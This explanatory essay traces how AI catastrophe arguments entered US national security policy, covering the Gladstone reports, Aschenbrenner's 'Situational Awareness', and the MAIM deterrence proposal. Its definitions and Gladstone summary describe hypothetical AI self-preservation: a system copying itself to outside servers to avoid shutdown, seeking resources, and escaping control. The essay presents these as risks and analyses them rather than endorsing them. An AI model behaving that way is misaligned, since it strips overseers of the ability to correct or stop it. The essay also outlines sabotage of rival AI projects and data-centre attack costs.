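# Taking AI Risk to the National Security Establishment

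## How AI risk reached security officials, 2017 to the Gladstone report of 2024

Since about 2017, some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to win over defence, intelligence and foreign policy officials. They have worked mostly in Washington, through think tanks, commissions, briefings and government jobs. They use security framing, meaning they present the dangers of AI as threats to national security that fall to the bodies dealing with spies, weapons and hostile states.

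The fears concern how capable AI becomes and who controls it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Such a system could keep a firm's accounts, write its software and negotiate its contracts. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could, for instance, take a day to find flaws in a power grid that engineers would need years to find. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and nobody has a reliable way to regain it. For example, a system might copy itself to outside servers because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

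Two further terms come from international relations. Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. For example, a government securitises an epidemic when it declares an emergency and sends soldiers to enforce a quarantine. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. If one country builds a missile shield, its neighbour may suspect preparations for a first strike and build more missiles.

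### Why this audience, and the first worry about it

Campaigners had practical reasons to seek out security officials. These officials have money, and the Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They see secret intelligence about foreign programmes and theft from American firms. The executive branch can restrict exports without waiting for a new law. Security officials also routinely plan for disasters that will probably never happen, unlike most of government. In GZERO's 2024 interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI pointed to the security community's long history with dangers on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

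Harris also found them receptive. He told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost any policymaker would listen seriously when he relayed safety researchers' worries, but that opinion polarised afterwards. Harris makes his living from such briefings, so he may remember them as better received than they were.

The first worry is that security officials learn to think in terms of rivals. In his review *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz (2024), who himself fears extinction from AI, complains that almost everyone in national security needs a concrete scenario, and that many can picture only a foreign human enemy. He thinks most of the danger comes from the AI systems themselves and the difficulty of directing them. He would still talk to these officials, because the threats they can picture are real and justify many of the same measures.

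That holds for some measures better than others. Protecting an AI company from theft makes sense whether one fears China or AI itself. Building AI faster makes sense only if one fears China, and it adds to the danger if the threat is AI itself.

### The early channel

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The race narrative developed in Washington around that plan. This is the claim that the United States and China are racing to build the most advanced AI and that the winner gains lasting dominance. Sam Altman of OpenAI used a version of it that year, when he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace, according to *New Yorker* reporting recounted by Transformer. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

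In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Its case rested on competition with China, but people whose main fear was a catastrophe from AI itself could support much of it.

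Some of those people already worked in the national security establishment. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and sat on Schmidt's commission. He also worked in the White House before becoming head of RAND, a research organisation with long-standing ties to the Pentagon, in 2022. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan went from CSET to White House posts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded both CSET and RAND. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer, which has published a critical account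 of much of this history, discloses that its own main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. *WIRED* traced key work on the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. It is less clear how much fear of AGI drove the decision. Transformer reports that the controls were partly motivated by fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, but it also dates the administration's serious concern with AGI to after the release of ChatGPT, a month after the controls. Shared employers and grants show that people worried about catastrophe had a hand in the controls, though concern about China's military alone could have led to the same policy.

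### The State Department commissions a report

Gladstone AI reached the same officials by a different route. Mowshowitz notes that it had no money from, or link to, effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that Open Philanthropy grew out of. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris ran an AI start-up until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, persuaded them that AI would keep improving as developers added computing power. From 2021 they briefed officials, who agreed that the risks were significant but said another department was responsible.

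Late that year, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, they found interest at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to that list. Gladstone, a company of four people, won the $250,000 contract. The brothers wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, delivered it on 26 February 2024 and released it on 11 March.

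For *Defense in Depth* (2024), Harris, Harris and Beall spoke over thirteen months with more than two hundred people: officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security experts, and staff of the leading AI companies. They also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction challenged their analysis and recommendations. The first page carries a disclaimer that the report's views do not reflect those of the State Department or the United States government. A department official repeated this to CNN (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*).

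The Gladstone report describes two dangers. The first is weaponisation, in which people use AI to carry out cyberattacks, design biological weapons, spread disinformation or direct swarms of robots. A companion document, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), explains why weaponisation could spread quickly. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model and can adapt it for attacks at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

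The second danger is loss of control. According to this argument, developers cannot yet ensure that a system they train takes on the goals they intended. A very capable system will find effective strategies for whatever goals it did take on, and for most goals those strategies include gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, since a system cannot pursue its goals once it is switched off. It could therefore cause harm that nobody intended. Harris and colleagues define AGI as systems that outperform people in all economic and strategically relevant domains, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

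The Gladstone report of 2024 argued that competition, above all between companies, makes both dangers worse. A firm that expects the first company to build AGI to take most of the profits has strong reason to spend on speed and little to spend on safety.

### The plan and its limits on computing power

The plan starts with steps a president could take in one to three years without Congress. An "AI Observatory" would track the field for the government, a task force would enforce interim safety rules on developers, and export controls would keep advanced chips subject to American policy. The government would use the time gained to train officials, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency, write contingency plans and fund research on making advanced AI safe.

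Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, to make rules and license both the training and the release of powerful models. Developers would face civil and criminal liability, and the government would have emergency powers to respond to fast-moving incidents. The last stage would extend the system internationally through a treaty, an International AI Agency to verify compliance, and joint controls with allies on the supply of chips.

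Harris and colleagues decide how strict the limits should be using "AI breakout timelines", the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current best. Arms controllers use "breakout" for the time a country would need to make the material for a nuclear bomb. The plan's example is a breakout time of 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Contingency planners state how much warning they need, and the regulator then sets rules tight enough that nobody operating outside them could train such a model sooner.

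A rough calculation, which is not Gladstone's, shows how many chips it would take to train GPT-4 in 18 months. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that the training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so the run would need about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might achieve 40 per cent, so about 1,100 chips would be needed. An actor with ten times as many would finish in under two months. If better algorithms halved the computation, 550 chips would be enough to finish in 18 months. A regulator that wants a fixed breakout time therefore has to keep tightening its limits as algorithms improve.

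The plan also sorts models into tiers by the computing power used to train them. The table shows the example tiers, as Mowshowitz reports them, alongside the two official thresholds of the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared those two thresholds in his newsletter.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Gladstone example, tier 2 | Lighter duties, including a test that can move the model up a tier |
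| 10²⁴ | Gladstone example, tier 3 | Developer needs approval and must guard the weights |
| 10²⁵ | Gladstone example, tier 4 | No development for now, because of the risk of loss of control |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Developer reports details to the EU |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of October 2023 | Developer reports to the government |

These numbers put GPT-4, which was already on sale, in the forbidden tier. TIME gives a milder version, with the example limit set just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

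### Critics, replies and what governments took up

The thresholds drew the strongest criticism. Mowshowitz liked the structure of the plan but thought that limits this low would gravely harm American competitiveness and push development overseas. He would have started licensing at 10²⁵ or, more realistically, 10²⁶, and banned nothing below 10²⁷. Edouard Harris replied in the comments on the review that the numbers were meant only to illustrate how to calculate a threshold, since any fixed figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that readers treat a published number as a proposal regardless of any caveats, and much of the reaction did treat the numbers that way.

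Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. He also doubted a proposal to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms, because open-source developers might move to Europe. Edouard Harris called that recommendation extremely challenging to make. He defended it by arguing that users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a published model and that nobody can recall it afterwards.

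Mowshowitz could find no explanation in the Gladstone plan of why China would sign a treaty whose supply-chain controls favoured America and its allies, or of what would happen if it refused. This is a serious gap in a plan intended to avert an arms race, and Gladstone's reply on thresholds does not resolve it.

Gladstone's evidence was thinner than its two hundred interviews suggest. It asked staff at the leading companies how likely AI was to cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and published a range of 4 to 20 per cent. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024) reports that Harris later said the range came from five to ten people. Gladstone warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. The question was also vague. Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI campaign that swung a presidential election might count. He found three alarming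 interviews about unprepared companies, and noted that a sceptic could assume these were the three most worried people of the two hundred. He wanted to know what percentage of the others agreed with them.

On loss of control, the Gladstone report concedes that there was no direct evidence that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely. It relies on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Critics such as the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who had dismissed extinction risk as unscientific the year before, consider that lack of evidence decisive and think present harms such as bias should come first. Gladstone answers that governments can address both, in proportion to the threat. David Bader, a data scientist whom Krietzberg interviewed, doubted that AGI was near and found a good deal of hype, yet still endorsed the advice to secure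 the companies and their supply chains, which doesn't depend on any view about AGI.

No government adopted the plan as a whole. The State Department would not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to its list, and the White House pointed to the executive order that President Biden had already signed. The administration departed from the plan on model weights. In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restricting them.

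U.S. policy came closest to Gladstone's plan on chip controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rules as aiming to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier. They are weak evidence of Gladstone's influence because they extended a policy that predated its contract. President Trump rescinded them within months. Something like licensing arrived only in 2026, with a nominally voluntary scheme for the most capable models.

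### Gladstone's second report

By April 2025 the brothers had turned to how the United States could build superintelligence under government protection, the subject of *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" had popularised the idea in June 2024, and a congressional commission on China had since recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The Harrises interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including former special forces operators and intelligence officers.

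Their central claim is that America has no lead until it secures its AI companies, all of which they consider "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. The security professionals they interviewed said the race might end with Chinese spies stealing what they need from an American company close to superintelligence, saboteurs slowing that company down, and Chinese firms finishing the work. On this view, a company that races ahead with poor security helps China build superintelligence.

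The most concrete evidence comes from a visit to a large data centre in November 2024. One former operator described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. The brothers also found that a single Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the small controller chips that supervise servers, so a saboteur could affect a great many servers through one company. They recommend that former operators test new data centres at the design stage, that America manufacture critical parts at home, and that defences at least make attacks traceable, so that attackers fear retaliation.

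Redactions hide the methods of attack, so outsiders cannot check the costs. The claim about penetration rests on anonymous insiders and on public cases such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI secrets to Chinese firms. Such cases show that espionage occurs, but they do not establish the insiders' further claim that foreign states regularly steal model weights. In 2024, Mowshowitz had found it odd that no stolen model had ever surfaced.

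The second report described the same two dangers as the first but proposed a different remedy. The Gladstone report of 2024 warned that an AGI arms race could bring war and fatal accidents, and proposed caps and a treaty. In 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that the race was already on. They wanted the American project to contribute to an offensive intelligence campaign to disrupt rival projects, which is the kind of protective step that sets off a security dilemma. They still thought it possible that nobody could control superintelligence, and said that this should weigh heavily in any strategy. The project would test methods of control as it went, and balance what it learned against "an imperative for speed".

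## Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and the arms race objection, 2024

Gladstone's first report asked officials to hold AI development back. A few months later, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that they would end up running it. His series of essays, published online in June 2024, makes a case with six premises:

1. AI improves predictably as developers add computing power and find better algorithms, and at current rates AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".
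2. Superintelligence follows within the decade, because hundreds of millions of copies of an AI researcher could do ten years of work on algorithms in a year or less.
3. Whoever has superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage, even over a state with nuclear weapons.
4. American AI companies cannot protect their work from foreign spies.
5. China can compete, by building more than America and stealing what it can't invent.
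6. The American government will therefore take charge of the work, in a project under way by 2027 or 2028.

The military claim, the least tested of Aschenbrenner's premises, rests on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. *Situational Awareness* puts the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compresses a century of military research into a decade, he reasons, a lead of one to three years could give as great an advantage as the coalition had. He suggests that better sensors could find missile submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He grants that unknown obstacles could slow this down.

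Aschenbrenner had firmer evidence on security. *Situational Awareness* reports that Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected of the companies, placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale. Level 3 would stop a country like North Korea, and level 4 might stop the most capable states. He worried even more about algorithms than about model weights, because an employee could explain a key idea in an hour's call. He argued that the companies would not fix this themselves, because a firm that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown for security falls behind its competitors, even though the country gains if every firm accepts it.

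Aschenbrenner shares the fear of loss of control, but sees it as a reason to stay ahead. He argues that America could stop for six months to make a system safe if it had a two-year lead, but would have to press on if its lead were only two months. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" during a close race, because either side could secretly restart and win within months. He proposes instead that democracies get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. They would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

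### The extrapolation and its record so far

The forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of the series, combines two trends. Developers roughly triple the computing power used to train the leading models each year. Better algorithms also make each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year. Together, the trends multiply what Aschenbrenner calls "effective compute" by about ten every year.

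At that rate, effective compute would be 10,000 times greater four years after GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's headline figure is 100,000, and the difference comes mostly from spending. He thought a hundredfold increase in raw computing power was very likely by the end of 2027 and a thousandfold increase plausible, with algorithms adding another hundredfold in either case. His headline figure therefore requires the thousandfold increase, which means a training cluster that costs $100 billion or more. The figure also depends a little on how one counts the years. GPT-4's release in March 2023 was about 4.8 years before the end of 2027, which gives a factor of roughly 63,000 at the same yearly rates. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a 100,000-fold gain would cut that to just over a minute, and a 10,000-fold gain to 13 minutes.

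Aschenbrenner then infers ability from effective compute, which grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expects another jump of that size to produce something like an expert with a doctorate. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting a model use a computer or think for longer before it answers.

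Sceptics had good grounds to call this timeline weak in 2024. Computing power can be measured, but the comparison with schoolchildren is only an analogy, and equal increases in computing power need not bring equal steps up that scale. Training data was also running short. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web, held about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Aschenbrenner admitted that progress might stall at this "data wall" but guessed that the companies would find a way past it.

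Events have since favoured him over the sceptics, at least on the technology.

| Forecast in the essay | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training grows about threefold a year | To end of 2027 | On track, judging by the largest data centres |
| Models beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Largely borne out; AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics |
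| Key AGI secrets leak to China | By mid-2026 | Not publicly established |
| Models do the work of an AI researcher | 2027 | Not yet due; AI writes most of the leading companies' code, but people still direct much of the work |
| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Private companies still build the leading models |

The figures on data centres closely match his rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, finds that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year, or 0.52 orders of magnitude. Capacity limits the computing power that goes into one model, but the two are not the same. Aschenbrenner also argued that only natural gas could power such sites quickly enough. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for one planned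 data centre. Aschenbrenner also urged that the clusters be kept out of the Gulf monarchies, but a very large one is being built in the United Arab Emirates.

The forecast about stolen secrets is harder to judge. Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones, as Aschenbrenner said they would if security did not improve. Theft would explain that, but so would good research in China and the many ideas that American companies publish or reveal through their products.

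This record has little bearing on the military premise or on what governments should do. Someone can expect AGI by 2027 and still think racing China to it is a terrible idea.

### From the essay to the commission

The essay reached readers well beyond the AI companies. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, and Harris and Harris credit it with popularizing an idea that people in the field had discussed for years.

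On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but proposed no specific investment strategy. They also quoted commissioner Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, as saying "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's nearly 800-page report contains no evidence for that statement and mentions AGI only where it recommends the project. It also refers to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3".

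The recommendation came five months after the essay and used the same metaphor. The essay may have made the proposal sound more normal, but the public record does not show that it prompted the proposal. Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea, and he did not mention Aschenbrenner. According to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken had spent two decades in Congress, including as senior national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, so he was very likely thinking about China before the essay appeared. Sam Altman had already used the comparison with intelligence officials in 2017.

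The interview also suggests which parts of the argument appealed to such people. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that America would have room to slow down, but neither commissioner spoke of using it that way.

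Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in his argument. He turned the essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund, which Goldman (2025) valued at $1.5 billion in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. An investor who bets on an AI boom benefits when governments believe in one, which is a reason to check his claims carefully. The fund's returns don't test those claims, since he could be right about superintelligence and still misjudge share prices.

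### Whether the essay helps create the race

In *The Project* Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He expects Washington to take over AI development whether or not people want it to, probably through something like its contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than by nationalising the companies. But he also advocates the project, calling it the only sane option and saying that an earlier start would be better. Officials who hear that a race is inevitable have a reason to start racing.

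Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, made this objection in the summer of 2024. He relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers had responded to ten dangers to humanity, among them nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and global warming. Sears distinguished between framing a danger as a security threat to the nation and framing it as a security threat to humanity. The national framing calls for military strength and an advantage over rivals, while the humanity framing calls for mutual restraint. Sears found that when the national framing prevailed, the powers usually failed to deal with the danger. After 1945, for example, they gave up on international control of atomic energy because each feared its rival's nuclear weapons more than the danger of nuclear weapons in general. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of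 "humanity".

Sears's cases are suggestive, but they can't show that the choice of words caused cooperation to fail. Two countries that already distrust each other are more likely both to talk about national survival and to fail at cooperation, regardless of the language used. Some of the partial successes, such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, came during the Cold War from governments preoccupied with national security. The ozone hole was also much cheaper to solve than AI is likely to be.

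Aschenbrenner's best reply is that rivals will notice anyway. Nobody can hide data centres that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or software that does an engineer's job, and he expects these to alert Beijing as well as Washington. That seems right, and it means that keeping quiet about AI's military value would not have prevented a race for long.

It does not settle when rivals notice, or what they conclude about American intentions. A Chinese leader who sees American companies selling chatbots and coding tools has less cause for alarm than one who sees the Pentagon announce a crash programme for military supremacy. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI. If so, announcing a Manhattan Project was one of the surest ways to alert it. Futerman's objection is therefore much stronger against the commission's recommendation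 than against Aschenbrenner's essay, and it barely applies to his advice on security, which companies could follow without declaring a race.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a later objection, accepts the premises but disputes the conclusion. It assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. This is the same Futerman, so the objection is not fully independent of the earlier one, although it makes a different argument and does not rely on Sears.

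If America is a year away from a weapon that would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China should regard the project as a threat to its existence and consider attacking the data centres before the weapon is ready, with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid such an attack. China might not understand what is at stake, but the case for racing assumes that it does. America might keep the project secret, which is hardly possible for a project that size. Or China might believe it can still win, which means the race is close.

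That last possibility is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He considers a close race the most dangerous situation because nobody can slow down for safety. A large lead allows time for safety, but it also gives the losing side its strongest motive to attack. He partly concedes this, writing that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous". Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a rival proposal from 2025, is meant to use that same incentive to keep the peace.

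Katzke and Futerman add two dangers for the country that wins the race. A system that can defeat a superpower's army could also defeat the country that built it if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. If the system stayed under control, the few people directing it would have power at home that no court or legislature could easily check. Aschenbrenner also worries about this, but he fears company bosses and trusts the constitution and the military chain of command to restrain a government project. Katzke and Futerman think that running the project quickly and in secret would weaken those restraints.

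If all this is right, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. They rank one country's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections can stop the race by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. If winning alone is instead worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, racing is worth 2 + 2*p* and holding back 1 + 2*p*. Racing is then always one point better, however much the two sides trust each other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is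 roughly how Aschenbrenner sees the situation.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a country would be better off winning the race than if there were no race. People will say yes if they expect the winner to control its superintelligence and escape attack, but probably no if they doubt either. It is odd for people who come to Washington because they fear loss of control to be confident that the winner would keep control.

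Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger on verification. He points out that the arms agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more could not change much, whereas a few months of cheating on superintelligence might be decisive. Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That looked doubtful in 2024 and looks more doubtful now. The most capable models are commercial products, and companies use the same kinds of chips and data centres to train them and to serve customers. An agreement would have to cover much of the AI industry, which makes it more intrusive and harder to win support for, though not impossible.

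The trap also applies only to those who want to win a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that an official could try to keep a general technological lead over China without joining such a race. They describe support for keeping that lead as the dominant view in American politics at the time.

### China's aims

Whether there is a race to join depends a good deal on China, whose official plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's 2017 plan set targets for the size of the industry and for laws and ethical standards. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science and public services, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues this. China has not pooled its computing power in one national project, although one would expect it to if its government thought that building AGI first would be decisive.

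Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek and Alibaba say openly that they want to build AGI. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available American ones. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public, the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and America had been restricting chip exports for four years by then. The controls look more like an effort to protect an important industry than an attempt to hide a crash programme.

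Companies in both America and China are racing to build AGI, but the evidence that the Chinese state is doing so remains thin. Kuiken responded to such doubts by arguing that America should always assume China might be further ahead than it appears, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. Secret programmes do exist, and if China is only a little behind, America would have little time to react to one. But no evidence could count against this rule. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and used it to justify a large build-up. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles at a time when America had dozens.

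If Beijing has not yet decided to race, American policy can still affect its decision. Announcing a Manhattan Project now would then be unwise, because it could push Beijing to race. Protecting the companies' secrets helps whether or not Beijing has decided.

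## Deterrence by sabotage and RAND's briefings, 2024 to 2026

Katzke and Futerman warned that an American superintelligence project would tempt rivals to attack it. In "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Schmidt had chaired the national security commission on AI, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued on security grounds against a national race to superintelligence. This was a surprising position for Wang, who in January had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War".

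The three share Aschenbrenner's military premise that the only state with superintelligence could overpower all the others, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If that state kept control of its system, it could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, they would be in danger anyway. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the stand-off in which each side expects sabotage and so doesn't attempt such a project.

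### The strategy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject three other policies, which Mowshowitz sets out in his review *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. They think no government that takes security seriously could defend a hands-off policy, which would put no limits on developers. A moratorium would stop development at some threshold, but states have no reliable way to check that their rivals have stopped. A bid for monopoly, such as Aschenbrenner's government project, would be too large to hide, and rivals would respond with hostile measures.

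Their alternative has three parts. Deterrence means MAIM. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and companies would guard model weights and build safeguards into their products. Competitiveness means making more chips at home, building drones and letting in more foreign AI scientists, so that the United States does not fall behind. It would still compete hard in AI, giving up only the attempt to reach superintelligence alone.

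MAIM relies on the threat of escalation. A state begins by spying on its rival's AI projects. It can then sabotage them covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, and after that launch open cyberattacks on the data centres. The next step is missile strikes on data centres or their power supply, and the last is attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

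Several measures are supposed to stop sabotage from turning into a war. Governments would discuss the escalation ladder and their red lines in advance, and distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and accept inspections. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival could no longer stop them.

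That last measure is hard to combine with nonproliferation. Companies would have to keep thieves and terrorists out while leaving foreign governments able to get in. The measure also contradicts Gladstone's second report, which called for data centres that saboteurs couldn't disable.

### When sabotage would pay

A small calculation shows what the threat depends on. It is an illustration, and the numbers do not come from the paper. Let *q* be the chance that a rival is close to dominance, *s* the chance that sabotage works, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds, and *C* the cost of the retaliation that sabotage provokes. A state gains from sabotage when

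*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *q* is 0.3, *L* is 100 and *C* is 10. If sabotage has a 0.5 chance of working, it is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is more than 10, so the state acts. If the chance is only 0.2, sabotage is worth 6 and the state does nothing. The state breaks even when the chance is one in three.

Mowshowitz points out that deterrence also requires each side to believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously, would attack to prevent it, and would either succeed or start a total war. He doubts that leaders would be that convinced about a technology nobody has seen. North Korea built nuclear weapons, correctly betting that no one would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear weapon is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence.

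### What rivals can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that states cannot estimate *q* well. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which leave little physical evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost far less than its American counterparts. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and interpret chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as evidence of a race to superintelligence.

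With the illustrative numbers and an even chance of success, a state attacks if it puts *q* above 0.2, so small errors in the estimate matter. An agency would recommend patience if it estimated 0.15 but sabotage if it estimated 0.25, and it is hard to imagine intelligence good enough to distinguish the two.

Vague red lines make the estimate even harder. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. AI already does part of this work, so it is unclear when a rival would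 say the line had been crossed.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, makes a related point in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, so a red line around research has to cover much of ordinary development. He also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor. Everyone would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI.

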